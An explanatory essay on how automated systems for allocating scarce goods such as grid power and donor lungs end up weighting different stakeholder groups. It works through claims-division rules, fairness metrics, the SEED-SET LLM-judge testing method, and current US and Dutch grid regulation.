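# Whose values an automated system should weigh when stakeholder groups disagree about a fair allocation

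## How an automated system comes to weigh one group's interests against another's

Automated allocation is the use of software to help divide a scarce good, such as electricity, donated food or donor organs, among people or organisations. Recipients often disagree about whether a division is fair, and the software cannot produce one until somebody has set, openly or by default, how much each group's interests count. People may also disagree about whose judgement should set these weights.

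Electricity is a convenient case because the quantities are clear and the industry is already adopting the software. Utilities now use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). The US Energy Department is funding tools that support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

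A grid company might use software to propose who gets power on a hot afternoon, when the network can deliver 100 megawatts to a rural district and a data centre that together want 160. The pairing comes from MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, which points out that both groups may want cheap and reliable power and still differ widely in their ethical priorities.

A stakeholder group is a set of people or an organisation whose interests an allocation affects. The groups here are the residents of the district and the company that owns the data centre. The operator is the body that runs the allocating system and can change its settings, in this case the grid company. An objective metric is a measurable result of an allocation, such as its cost, the stability of the voltage or the hours a customer goes without power. A criterion is a statement of which metrics a group cares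 about and in what order or proportion. The residents' criterion might put outages first and price a distant second. A weight is the number or rule that sets how much one metric, group or person counts relative to another. An aggregation rule is a procedure that combines several groups' rankings or scores into one.

### Where the values get in

An operator's ordinary engineering choices can favour one group over another, even if the operator never writes down a view about fairness. One such choice is which metrics to track. Software that tracks only cost and voltage cannot detect that a cheap plan leaves poorer neighbourhoods more exposed to outages. MIT News gives this as an example of a result that may be technically optimal and still unfair. Another choice is the unit of measurement. Network models usually record power at a bus, a connection point that may serve many homes, and according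 to *Fairly Wired* (2025), schemes that share out cuts between buses are often unfair between households.

The objective function is the quantity that the software maximises or minimises. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) modelled an operator restoring supply after a disaster with too few repair crews and too little power, and compared several objectives on the same damaged network. One minimises the total cost of restoration. Another puts progressively more emphasis on the places with the lowest average service. A further version minimises the worst shortfall after weighting each place by its score on a social vulnerability index, while guaranteeing every place a set fraction of the service it would otherwise have had. They note that pursuing efficiency alone can send crews to large loads and leave small or isolated communities waiting substantially longer.

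Constraints are limits that every acceptable plan must respect. They are stricter than weights because no gain elsewhere can justify breaking them. The model in *Shift or curtail?* (2026) splits a data centre's demand into firm, shiftable and interruptible shares. The software may move the shiftable share to another time or place and may curtail the interruptible share on set terms, but it can cut the firm share only by involuntary shedding, as with ordinary customers' load. An analyst who enters a data centre as mostly firm therefore gives it nearly the same protection as the households around it, while entering it as mostly interruptible makes it the natural place to cut.

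Officials argue over rules of this kind in public. PJM, the largest US grid operator, wanted to cut power to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more first in a shortage, unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). Federal regulators rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In July 2026, during a heatwave, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). These were human decisions, but a programmer could write either one into an allocating system as a constraint.

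The weights in an automated system can disadvantage a group without an explicit rule to do so. In a simulation from *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a controller has to cut power over one day to two groups of customers, one of which has medical or accessibility needs. The controller minimises a weighted cost of the cuts. The weighting disadvantages the protected group only implicitly, but that group bears 49.72 of the 76.51 megawatt-hours of cuts. When a different rule takes over, with proportional cuts, a cap on disparity and some supply lines held in reserve, the protected group's loss falls to 14.22 megawatt-hours. The researchers used synthetic data and deliberately held the total constant, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but are little evidence of how often real grids behave this way.

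Someone also has to choose the test for judging the output. A plan can pass on total cost but fail on the gap between the best-served and worst-served customers, and a group that had no part in choosing the test may not accept the result. One recent method, SEED-SET, uses a language model to compare outcomes on a group's behalf. Any test also requires a record, and an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons behind them.

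### One hundred megawatts, two claims

Economists call the grid company's situation a claims problem, in which a group of agents have claims on a resource and there is not enough of it to meet them all (Thomson, 2014, *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*). The modern literature began with Barry O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982), which discusses four sons who share an inheritance. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) then worked out the logic of another Talmudic case, in which a man dies owing three creditors more than his estate can pay. The grid company has 100 megawatts to allocate. The district claims 40 and the data centre claims 120, so the shortfall is 60.

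Proportional division gives each group the same fraction of its claim, here 100/160, or 0.625, so the district receives 25 megawatts and the data centre 75. The rationale in Aumann and Maschler is that each dollar of debt should get the same treatment, regardless of who is owed it. Someone defending the rule on the grid would say that a megawatt of need should count the same whoever needs it.

Equal awards, capped at the claim, instead gives each party the same amount unless it asked for less. An even split would be 50 each, but the district asked for only 40, so it gets 40 and the data centre gets the remaining 60. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, adopted this rule for bankruptcy. The rationale is that everyone has an equal right to the common supply until they have all they asked for, and that asking for more does not enlarge that right.

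Under equal losses the two groups split the shortfall. Each gives up 30 megawatts, which leaves the district with 10 and the data centre with 90. A sincere defender would say that both groups made plans around a full supply, that the shortage is nobody's fault, and that each should therefore carry the same part of it. Maimonides reasoned this way himself in a different case. When all the bidders at an auction back out and the seller is left with a loss, he divides the loss equally among them, with no bidder paying more than the bid. (If equal losses would push a small claimant below zero, the rule stops at zero.)

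The contested-garment rule is named after a Talmudic ruling about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and they receive three quarters and one quarter respectively. The lesser claimant has conceded half the garment, so they split only the disputed half evenly. On the grid, the district claims 40 of the 100 megawatts and so concedes 60 to the data centre. The data centre claims more than the whole supply and concedes nothing. They split the disputed 40 megawatts evenly, so the district gets 20 and the data centre gets 60 + 20 = 80. The rule is appealing because neither side can dispute power it never claimed, and neither has priority over power that both claim.

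Aumann and Maschler note an old objection to applying this ruling to bankruptcy. The two claims to the garment cannot both be right, whereas a bankrupt's debts are all valid and there is too little money to pay them. They accept the difference but do not see why it should make the principle inapplicable. They also prove that, for any number of claimants, there is exactly one division in which every pair splits its combined share by the contested-garment rule, so the rule still works with a third customer on the line.

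| Rule | Rural district (MW) | Data centre (MW) | Share of claim received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards, capped at the claim | 40 | 60 | 100% and 50% |
| Proportional | 25 | 75 | 62.5% each |
| Contested garment | 20 | 80 | 50% and 67% |
| Equal losses | 10 | 90 | 25% and 75% |

The table lists the rules in the district's order of preference, which is the reverse of the data centre's. All four use the full 100 megawatts, so no rule is better for both groups and an engineer cannot reject any of them as wasteful. Self-interest predicts which rule each group will argue for, but the reasons for each rule do not depend on self-interest. If the small claimant were a data centre and the large one a city, the same four arguments would support the opposite sides.

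Using an optimiser still requires choosing how to weigh the groups' interests. Suppose the grid company tells its software to maximise a plain weighted sum of the megawatts delivered. If a megawatt for the district has even a slightly higher weight, the district gets 40 megawatts and the data centre gets 60. If a megawatt for the data centre has the slightly higher weight, the data centre gets all 100. With equal weights, every split that uses the whole supply scores the same, so the result depends on arbitrary details of the solver.

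The rules also respond differently to the size of a claim, which matters because the claimant usually supplies the number. If the data centre asks for 200 megawatts instead of 120, equal awards still gives the district 40 and the data centre 60. The contested garment rule still gives them 20 and 80, because claiming more than the whole supply doesn't increase the amount in dispute. But proportional division cuts the district's share from 25 megawatts to about 17, and equal losses cuts it from 10 to nothing. An operator who favours either of these last two rules has to be able to check claims and decide whether forecast demand counts as much as a signed contract.

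Aumann and Maschler give a reason against equal losses in this case. They suggest that people who receive more than half of a claim think about what they lost, while people who receive less than half write the claim off and think about what they got, and that it is unjust to treat some claimants one way and some the other. Equal losses does this here, because the data centre keeps three quarters of its claim and the district loses three quarters of its own. The other three rules leave neither group below half. This is an argument about fairness, and a defender of equal losses can reply that a loss of 30 megawatts is the same size whichever group bears it.

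### Fair shares on a distribution network

Engineers who study distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that bring power to homes and businesses, use a similar set of rules. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the utilitarian notion as their baseline, which seeks the largest total regardless of who receives it. Egalitarian schemes make shares of a good or a burden as equal as possible. On the 100-megawatt grid, equalising the power delivered would give equal awards, and equalising the cuts would give equal losses. Proportional schemes follow demand or installed capacity. Meritocratic schemes reward members who contribute more value. None of the four rules does this, because a claim carries no information about contribution. Threshold schemes switch between efficiency and fairness at a set limit. Bargaining, as this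 literature uses the term, is a tunable compromise between total output and disparity, and is unrelated to the garment.

Two operators can allocate power differently and both truthfully tell residents that everyone got equal treatment, because equality depends on the metric. Mao and colleagues use "horizontal fairness" to mean comparable service, which they measure as the fraction of demand that each place receives. Equal fractions give the district 25 megawatts, but it gets 40 if the operator instead equalises megawatts, capped at each place's claim.

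Their other notion, vertical fairness, gives more consideration to communities that an outage would hurt more. It aims to make the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. Suppose shortfalls are measured in megawatts, and one megawatt missing in the district counts as much as *w* megawatts missing at the data centre. The largest weighted shortfall is then smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which happens when the district goes short by 60/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1 the district gets 10 megawatts, as it does under equal losses. With *w* = 2 it gets 20, as under the contested-garment rule, and with *w* = 3 it gets 25, as under the proportional rule. As *w* grows without limit, the district's share approaches 40. In this example, then, anyone who picks a division rule also picks a weight, whether or not they realise it.

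Location adds a disadvantage that customers' claims don't reflect. Connection points nearer a substation have access to more power because the cables and lines that serve them have less impedance, as *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) explains. In *Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity*, Rubbers, Kerckhove and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects customers' ability to install solar panels or other small generators. They took four real low-voltage feeders, the cables that run from a local transformer to its customers, from north-west England and calculated how much generation each could accept within its voltage and current limits. On a feeder with 30 customers mostly along one line, the largest possible total was 922 kilowatts, with the capacity concentrated near the substation. Giving every customer the same capacity reduced the total to 325 kilowatts,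 a loss of 65%, because the first point to reach its voltage limit then limits everyone's capacity. This lost fraction, which engineers call the price of fairness, was 37% on a feeder of comparable size with many short branches.

Those figures concern generation, but customers on a remote stretch of line can face a similar disadvantage as consumers. In the restoration model of Mao and colleagues, an area with no path to a supply loses service that later reallocation cannot make up. On their test network, the operator had to repair an isolated area's supply path sooner to help it, but could improve matters among connected customers by redistributing power. Some plans met both the horizontal and the vertical fairness benchmarks at a lower cost than the reference equal-service plan, though the vulnerability scores were illustrative.

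Deciding how much total output to give up for a more even result again means setting a weight. Rubbers and colleagues write their compromise as *K* times the total, minus (1 − *K*) times the largest gap between any user and the average, with *K* between 0 and 1. With the 100 megawatts, if *K* is above one third and below 1, the best answer is 40 for the district and 60 for the data centre. If *K* is below one third, the best answer is 40 for each, which closes the gap by leaving 20 megawatts idle, at the data centre's expense and with no gain for the district. Rubbers and colleagues suggest choosing *K* at the bend in the curve that plots inequality against lost output, but they give no reason why the people on the line should accept that choice. De Carvalho and colleagues make a related complaint about two other adjustable measures of fairness, for which it is unclear what value to use or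 how much changing it alters the allocation.

There are three main views on who or what should decide how much weight each group's interests receive. The first is that an accountable authority should decide, such as the operator under a regulator's supervision, and that it must justify the weights and answer for the results. The second is that the people affected should decide, with the operator gathering and combining their judgements. The third is that principles of justice determine the right weights, regardless of what the authority or the groups prefer.

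## How one AI evaluation encodes a group's values

Somebody has to express the weights in a form that software can use, no matter who sets them. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this with a group's own idea of a good outcome in *SEED-SET* (Scalable Evolving Experimental Design for System-level Ethical Testing). All but one of the researchers work at MIT, and the other works at the defence company Saab. The US military research agency DARPA funded the project.

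SEED-SET is a testing method and doesn't allocate anything itself. It treats a system as a black box, simulates it under different conditions, and looks for the cases that matter most to a particular group. Each simulation takes time and each judgement takes someone's attention, so nobody can test every case. The method therefore uses the results so far to choose the next test.

The method also splits the question of how good a scenario is for a group into what would happen, measured in objective metrics such as cost, and how much the group would value that result. The researchers make this split because people judge outcomes they can perceive. A resident has opinions about bills and outages, but probably none about inverter settings.

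### Two statistical models and a search rule

A scenario, written *x*, is a list of settings, and a simulator turns it into *y*, a list of objective metrics. To avoid simulating everything, SEED-SET trains a statistical model to predict *y* from *x*. The model is a Gaussian process, a method for estimating an unknown curve or surface from a few measured points. For any untested point it gives a best estimate and a margin of error, which widens with distance from the measurements. If two batteries cost 20 and four cost 40, a Gaussian process might put three batteries at about 30 with a narrow margin, and ten batteries at some higher figure with a very wide one. (The researchers use a variational version, which summarises the data with a small set of representative points to save computing time.)

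A second Gaussian process predicts a hidden preference score from the metrics. Nobody can observe this score directly, so the method infers it from pairwise comparisons, questions that show two outcomes and ask which is better. The researchers' own web explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, gives the link between scores and answers in a simple form:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = Φ(*h*(*y*₁) − *h*(*y*₂))

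Here *h* is the hidden score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Two outcomes with equal scores each win half the time. An outcome with a lead of 1 wins about 84% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins about 98%. The software finds the scores that best explain the answers. Only differences between scores matter, and they measure how consistently the answers favour one outcome over another. So an operator who fitted one score for the residents and another for the data centre could not tell from the two numbers whose loss was larger.

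The answers come from an LLM proxy, a large language model instructed to judge outcomes on behalf of a person or group. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the metrics for two outcomes and the group's criterion in plain English, and the model replies with 1 or 2. Parashar told MIT News that human evaluators can tire and become inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios. According to the explainer, a tester could replace the language model with a survey of real stakeholders without changing the rest of the method.

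SEED-SET then scores each candidate for the next test:

V(*x*) = I(*g*ₓ; *y* | D) + E[ I(*h*ᵧ; *z* | D) + E[*h*ᵧ] ]

D is the data collected so far, *g* is the model of outcomes, *h* is the model of preferences, and *z* is the group's judgement of an outcome. I is mutual information, the amount by which a new observation is expected to reduce uncertainty, and E is an average over the models' predictions.

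- I(*g*ₓ; *y* | D) is large where the outcome model is unsure what would happen. In the explainer's version, each metric contributes ½ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the model's uncertainty and η is the noise in the measurement. A metric contributes 0.35 if the two are equal and 1.15 if the uncertainty is three times the noise.
- I(*h*ᵧ; *z* | D) is large where the preference model is unsure what the group would say, which is mostly near the boundary between outcomes it favours and outcomes it doesn't.
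- E[*h*ᵧ] is the expected preference score. It steers the search towards outcomes that the group probably likes.

The outer average is needed because nobody has simulated *x* yet. The expected score and the information about preferences both depend on *y*, so the software averages them over the outcomes the first model predicts.

In the grid experiment, the researchers started with ten random comparisons. In each later round, they simulated the pair of scenarios with the highest V, asked the language model which scenario was better, and updated both statistical models.

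The formula adds its three terms without any coefficients. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar et al., 2026) gives a more general rule in which a number β multiplies the value of information. At β = 0, the search pursues only outcomes already expected to be good, while with a large β it uses more tests for learning. β affects how thoroughly a tester explores outcomes that a group might reject, though it does not weigh one group against another. Somebody has to choose β or, as in the paper, a schedule for changing it during the search.

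### The power-grid experiment

The grid experiment was about where to put distributed energy resources, which are small local units such as solar inverters and batteries. That is a different problem from sharing out megawatts on a hot afternoon. Parashar and colleagues simulated two standard test networks, with 5 and 30 buses. The smaller network has 10 variables. The larger has 20 yes-or-no variables that set which locations get a unit, and these alone allow more than a million layouts. Another 20 variables limit each location's reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no useful work.

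The simulator reports four metrics for each layout:

- **Voltage fairness** is how uniform the voltage is across the network.
- **Cost** combines installing the units and providing reactive power.
- **Priority** is how well the layout serves underserved or rural buses.
- **Resilience** is how well the network keeps its voltages above a set threshold.

"Fairness" has a narrow meaning here. A layout could deliver perfectly even voltage and still send the whole bill to one village.

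GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was the judge. Its prompt ranked priority first and cost second, and excluded voltage fairness and resilience. The researchers ran each method five times with different random seeds. MIT News describes a rural community and a data centre as an illustration, but neither was a group in this experiment. The priority metric covers rural buses, but no criterion came from rural residents, and the experiment included no data centre.

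To compare methods, the researchers needed a measure of success. They had no true record of anyone's preferences, so they wrote a formula to stand in for the judge's: priority minus half of cost. The baselines were:

- random sampling;
- a single Gaussian process that predicts preferences straight from the settings, without modelling the metrics in between;
- two versions of a method that learns a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios, one with a straight boundary and one with a curved one;
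- on the small network only, four versions of BOPE, an earlier method that treats learning preferences and running experiments as separate stages.

SEED-SET reached the highest preference scores on both networks. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small network but failed on the large one, which supports the researchers' case for modelling outcomes and values separately. The comparison with the boundary-learning methods is less informative because, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge, those methods were designed to predict answers accurately, not to generate test cases. The researchers also report that the curved version optimised quickly with its adjustable parameter at 0, but the published comparison uses 0.3. That version had direct access to the scoring formula, though, which a real tester would not have.

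SEED-SET found up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the baselines with the same testing budget, though MIT News puts the figure at "more than twice". The explainer defines an optimal case as one in the top tenth by preference score, which is calculated with a formula the researchers wrote. The result is good evidence that the search efficiently finds outcomes that score well on that formula, but it cannot show that any group would endorse those outcomes.

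The researchers checked their formula against GPT-4o's judgments. They had GPT-4o compare sampled outcomes in pairs, then ranked the outcomes with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for video games. On both networks the trends roughly matched those from the formula, so the formula is a reasonable approximation of GPT-4o's choices under this prompt.

A high preference score can mean a bad outcome. In another experiment, a simulated drone decides whether to spray retardant on burning buildings, and the prompt defines the preferred scenario as the one with more chemical damage and a higher risk of spread. Such a scenario was "optimal" because the researchers wanted difficult cases. The same software can search for allocations that a group likes or failures that it fears, depending on a few lines of text.

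### Two stakeholders, then four

Parashar and colleagues also tested whether the results change with the criterion. On the 30-bus network, they ran the method once for Stakeholder A, who cares mainly about priority, and once for Stakeholder B, who cares mainly about low cost. The best scenario for A had high priority and high cost, while the best for B had low priority and low cost.

An operator could use a pair of runs like this to find out how far apart two groups are before building anything. If the residents' best layout were nearly the same as the data centre's, there would be little to argue about. But each run finds the best layout for only one group, so when the layouts differ, the operator has no rule for choosing between them.

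In a further test, the researchers used a single prompt to list what each of four groups cares about and to ask the language model to prefer scenarios that best led to a compromise, balancing the groups' values fairly. They then removed one item from one group's list and ran the test again.

| Group | Concerns in the first run | Concerns in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | fairness, priority | fairness, priority |
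| Utility operator | resilience, cost | resilience |
| Community advocate | fairness, priority | fairness, priority |
| Market operator | cost | cost |

Once the utility operator's list no longer included cost, the search settled on layouts with much higher cost and higher priority. Parashar and colleagues explain that the first set of lists emphasizes cost more because the utility operator names it too. A concern therefore counted for more when two groups named it instead of one.

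The aggregation rule in this test was an instruction to compromise fairly, which the researchers left GPT-4o to interpret. Several precise rules would fit that instruction, including a majority vote. For example, two layouts might be equally resilient, with one better on fairness and priority and the other cheaper. In the first run, the policymaker and the community advocate would vote for the fairer layout and both operators for the cheaper one, producing a tie. In the second run, the utility operator has no reason to prefer either, so the fairer layout would win by two votes to one. Another rule gives each group one point to divide equally among its concerns. Cost then gets 1.5 of the 4 points in the first run and 1 in the second. A third rule protects whichever group does worst. Cost would probably have risen less under this rule, because the market operator cares only about cost in both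 runs.

The reported shift is in the direction that voting or dividing points would predict, but it isn't enough to determine which rule, if any, the model followed. The researchers compared the two runs only on cost and priority, so the effect on resilience, the one concern left to the utility operator, is also unknown. They also had no independent standard for a fair compromise. They chose this test because a handwritten score could not capture such preferences.

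There is a case for letting repeated concerns count more, since low prices arguably matter more if two separate groups need them than if only one does. But whoever writes the prompt also decides what counts as a separate group. The policymaker and the community advocate have identical lists, so merging them would leave fairness and priority with one mention each. On the grid company's network, an engineer could list the rural district once but list the data centre's owner, investors and customers separately. A rule that counts groups would then give the data centre's side three votes to the district's one, without anyone entering a weight. Making the rule explicit would at least let the district see and contest it, although impossibility theorems limit what any such rule can achieve.

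### A criterion that goes round in a circle

The published prompt for the main grid experiment raises a problem even with a single group. It tells the model to compare priority scores first and, if they are within 0.5 of each other, to treat them as very close and prefer the cheaper option, even if its priority is slightly lower. This seems a sensible way to put underserved areas first without wasting money. The argument that follows is inferred from the text of the prompt, and Parashar and colleagues report no such result.

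Suppose there are three layouts. Layout A has a priority score of 0.8 and costs 100, B has 0.4 and costs 90, and C has 0.0 and costs 80.

| Comparison | Gap in priority | What decides | Preferred layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | cost | B |
| B and C | 0.4 | cost | C |
| A and C | 0.8 | priority | A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so every layout loses to another. Under the rule, the priority lost in going from A to B or from B to C is negligible, but the combined loss from A to C is decisive.

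No hidden score can reproduce these answers. B would have to score higher than A, and C higher than B, so C would have to score higher than A. But A beats C. SEED-SET's preference model assumes that one score lies behind all the answers and treats contradictions as noise. If it had only these three answers, its best fit would give all three layouts the same score and predict a 50% chance of either layout winning in each pair, although the criterion gives a definite answer every time.

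The researchers' scoring formula trades priority against cost at a fixed rate, so its rankings have no cycles and can't match the prompt's on every pair. With cost measured in hundreds, A scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, B scores −0.05 and C scores −0.4. The formula ranks A above B and B above C, and the prompt reverses both.

How often this matters depends on the scenarios. A cycle requires that neighboring options have similar priority, that the extremes differ more, and that lower-priority options cost less. The last condition should be common on a grid, because extra units raise both priority and cost. GPT-4o may also not follow the rule exactly. The TrueSkill check suggests that a single score captures the broad trend, even if it gets particular pairs wrong.

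The size of the threshold matters as much as the cycle. The prompt gives no range for the priority score. If the range is 0 to 1, and two layouts have scores drawn evenly and independently from it, cost would settle the comparison three quarters of the time, because the scores would differ by less than the 0.5 threshold. That would happen even though priority is supposed to be primary. On a wider scale, cost would settle fewer comparisons. A community advocate who approved the wording without seeing the range would not know how much they had conceded.

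Rewriting the criterion can remove the cycle, but each rewrite changes what the group is asking for. A fixed exchange rate between cost and priority, as in the scoring formula, lets a large enough saving outweigh any loss of priority. Ranking strictly by priority, with cost used only to break exact ties, would justify any expense for the smallest gain in priority. Sorting the scores into bands, say below 0.5 and above it, would put A first, then C, then B, but it would also treat 0.49 and 0.51 as different in kind. The group, or someone acting for it, has to choose between these options, and that choice doesn't come up when a language model compares one pair at a time.

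### What the method takes as given

Parashar and colleagues explicitly assume that the system does not change during testing and that the range of possible scenarios is known in advance. They also assume that users report their true preferences, that each user's criterion stays fixed, and that the list of objective metrics is complete.

Assuming that groups report their values truthfully is reasonable in a laboratory test but doubtful in a dispute over a scarce good. In the four-group test, listing cost as a concern of a second group led to cheaper layouts. A real utility that knew this would have a reason to list cost even if it cared little about it, just as a data centre gains by inflating its claim under proportional division.

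The assumption of a fixed criterion conflicts somewhat with the researchers' motivation, since they describe values as evolving and criticise fixed tests for needing constant revision. SEED-SET can accommodate a new criterion, but someone has to notice that the group has changed its mind and run the comparisons again. Residents might well revise their views after seeing what their stated criterion leads to.

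An incomplete list of metrics is harder to fix. The researchers acknowledge that missing objectives can make the testing inaccurate. If the simulator does not report hours without power, no wording of the prompt can make them factor into the judge's decision, because the judge receives only the metrics.

The researchers do not say whose criterion an operator should use. Their ethics statement reads: "We make no recommendations or comments on the correctness of any ethical criteria". According to the explainer, SEED-SET leaves humans to judge whether a system is ethical. The software would therefore run in the same way whether a regulator or the residents wrote the criterion, or someone derived it from a theory of justice.

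No stakeholders took part in the grid experiments, and the researchers wrote the criteria themselves. They varied the language model and the prompt in the fire experiment, and they also compared the method's output with data on real travellers. MIT News reported that they still needed to run a user study to learn whether the scenarios help people make real decisions. In June 2026 the project page of Parashar and colleagues still described the code as "to be released soon". *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead author and researchers at MIT and Nvidia, develops the search for informative tests further and applies it to failures in driving and robotics, where a safety metric defines failure and no stakeholder groups are involved.

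## The view that an accountable operator or regulator should set the weights

On one view, a legally accountable body should set the weights. In the case of the grid company with 100 megawatts to share out, the company would set them under rules that a regulator has approved. The district and the data centre may never agree, but the company still has to cut 60 megawatts, and the customers who lose power should be able to find out who decided to cut them off and why.

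A grid operator has legal duties to all its customers, including a duty not to discriminate unfairly between them. Its engineers know which line will overload next and how fast a data centre can switch to its own generators, and few residents do. A customer who objects can go to the regulator and then to a court, where the operator has to give reasons. If the weights came from a survey average, there would be nobody to question about the reasons behind them.

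On this view, an evaluation should only measure the effects of each weighting and report them to the responsible body. SEED-SET fits that role because its researchers decline to judge any ethical criterion. In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) present a similar tool for organ policy, intended to let people without technical training explore the trade-offs and form their own value judgements.

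### Who decides between data centres and households

In the United States, state commissions set the utility rates that most households pay. A utility proposes rates, consumer advocates and large customers present evidence for or against them, and the commissioners decide. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, where rates must be "just and reasonable".

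Data centres generally pay for their own electricity and connection (Harder, 2026, *Who pays for the AI power boom?*), but utilities can spread the cost of new power plants and wider grid upgrades among all customers. It is hard to determine how much of that cost households bear. More than half of states have taken or considered steps to protect residential customers, and Congress is considering a bill that would make large data centres cover more infrastructure costs, even if they cancel their projects.

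One common step is a special tariff for large loads. In July 2025, Ohio's commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio that makes large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data centre that signed up for 200 megawatts and used 120 would pay for 170. The 85% minimum, in effect a weight approved by the commission, discourages the inflated claims that distort proportional division and moves the risk of paying for an unused power line from households to the data centre.

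Federal rules are still unsettled. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, including their protections against shifting costs onto other customers. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the orders did not change any tariff. They also did less than the Trump administration wanted. FERC then rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail new data centres first. On November 16 the major operators filed new proposals, summarised in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM now wants to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for data centres that bring their own capacity.

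Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, and the state legislature set a priority itself. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires most customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect after that year to have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders emergency outages. The law would cover the 120-megawatt data centre but not the households in the district.

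In July 2026 the Texas utility commission voted unanimously for standards meant to prevent cascading outages. It also let a data centre locate beside a wind farm, on condition that the centre cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies. In September it adopted connection rules softer than its March draft, with longer deadlines and no non-refundable fee, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Governor Greg Abbott has ordered an audit of every data centre request in the connection queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

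The Netherlands has a more explicit ranking. Many Dutch grids have no room for new customers, and in 2024 the regulator, the ACM, replaced first come, first served with a priority order for those waiting. Projects that relieve congestion, such as some batteries, come first, followed by safety services such as the police, and then basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water. A commercial data centre has no priority, however much it would pay. The order determines who gets new capacity and does not cover emergency cuts.

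People wrote all of these rules. On the grid, AI mainly forecasts and advises, and human operators order emergency outages. Some protective relays disconnect customers automatically when the grid's frequency falls too far, but they follow fixed settings on circuits that engineers choose in advance.

### The Pareto frontier

A plan is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative makes one group better off without making another worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such plans. On the 100-megawatt grid, it contains every split that uses the full supply and gives the district no more than it asked for, including the splits produced by all four division rules. Computing the frontier would eliminate the wasteful plans but resolve none of the disagreement between the two groups.

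The calculation is more useful when wasteful plans are hard to spot, as they were with donor lungs. In the United States, a candidate's place in the queue for a lung depends on a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of ratings for factors such as medical urgency and distance from the donor hospital. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped to choose the weights, as they describe in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023). For each limit on the median distance a lung travels, they searched for the weights that would minimise deaths on the waiting list without widening existing disparities in transplant rates. The rules then in force were far from the frontier. In simulations, other policies had the same median distance and more than 100 fewer deaths a year.

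On the frontier, saving more lives meant moving lungs farther. Papalexopoulos and colleagues found an "inflection point" where closeness to the donor hospital has about 10% of the total weight. Lower weights made lungs travel farther but saved few extra patients, higher weights raised deaths substantially, and the committee in charge chose 10%.

A bend like this makes the choice easier, but somebody still has to make it. For example, three hypothetical policies might have median distances of 160, 200 and 300 nautical miles and 1,000, 930 and 920 deaths, respectively. Moving from the first to the second adds about 0.6 miles of median distance for each life saved, and moving from the second to the third adds 10. The middle policy is best for anyone whose limit is between 0.6 and 10 extra miles per life saved, which probably includes most people who care about both outcomes. Someone who would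 accept 20 extra miles to save a life should still choose the third.

The frontier also depends on which outcomes the analysts plot. The dashboard that Papalexopoulos and colleagues built for the committee covered deaths, life expectancy, travel, cost and differences between groups of patients. Their list of outcomes does not include how often the organisations that place organs would bypass the ranking. Such bypassing later became the main reason for changing the weights.

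### The donor lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes US transplant policy under federal oversight. Its older lung rules sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle around the donor hospital. Analysts used past decisions to estimate the weights implicit in those rules, and Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that proximity accounted for 81% of the weight. That figure compares a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, so it overstates the effect in practice. With more realistic distances, proximity still outweighed every other factor.

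In 2020 the OPTN asked the transplant community what the weights should be. Participants compared pairs of attributes on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The 196 respondents took eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of them, patients 31% and the general public or others 5%. According to minutes from OPTN (2020), two thirds of the patient group had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Only 17% of its 57 members, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff replied that informed participants mattered more than a very large sample.

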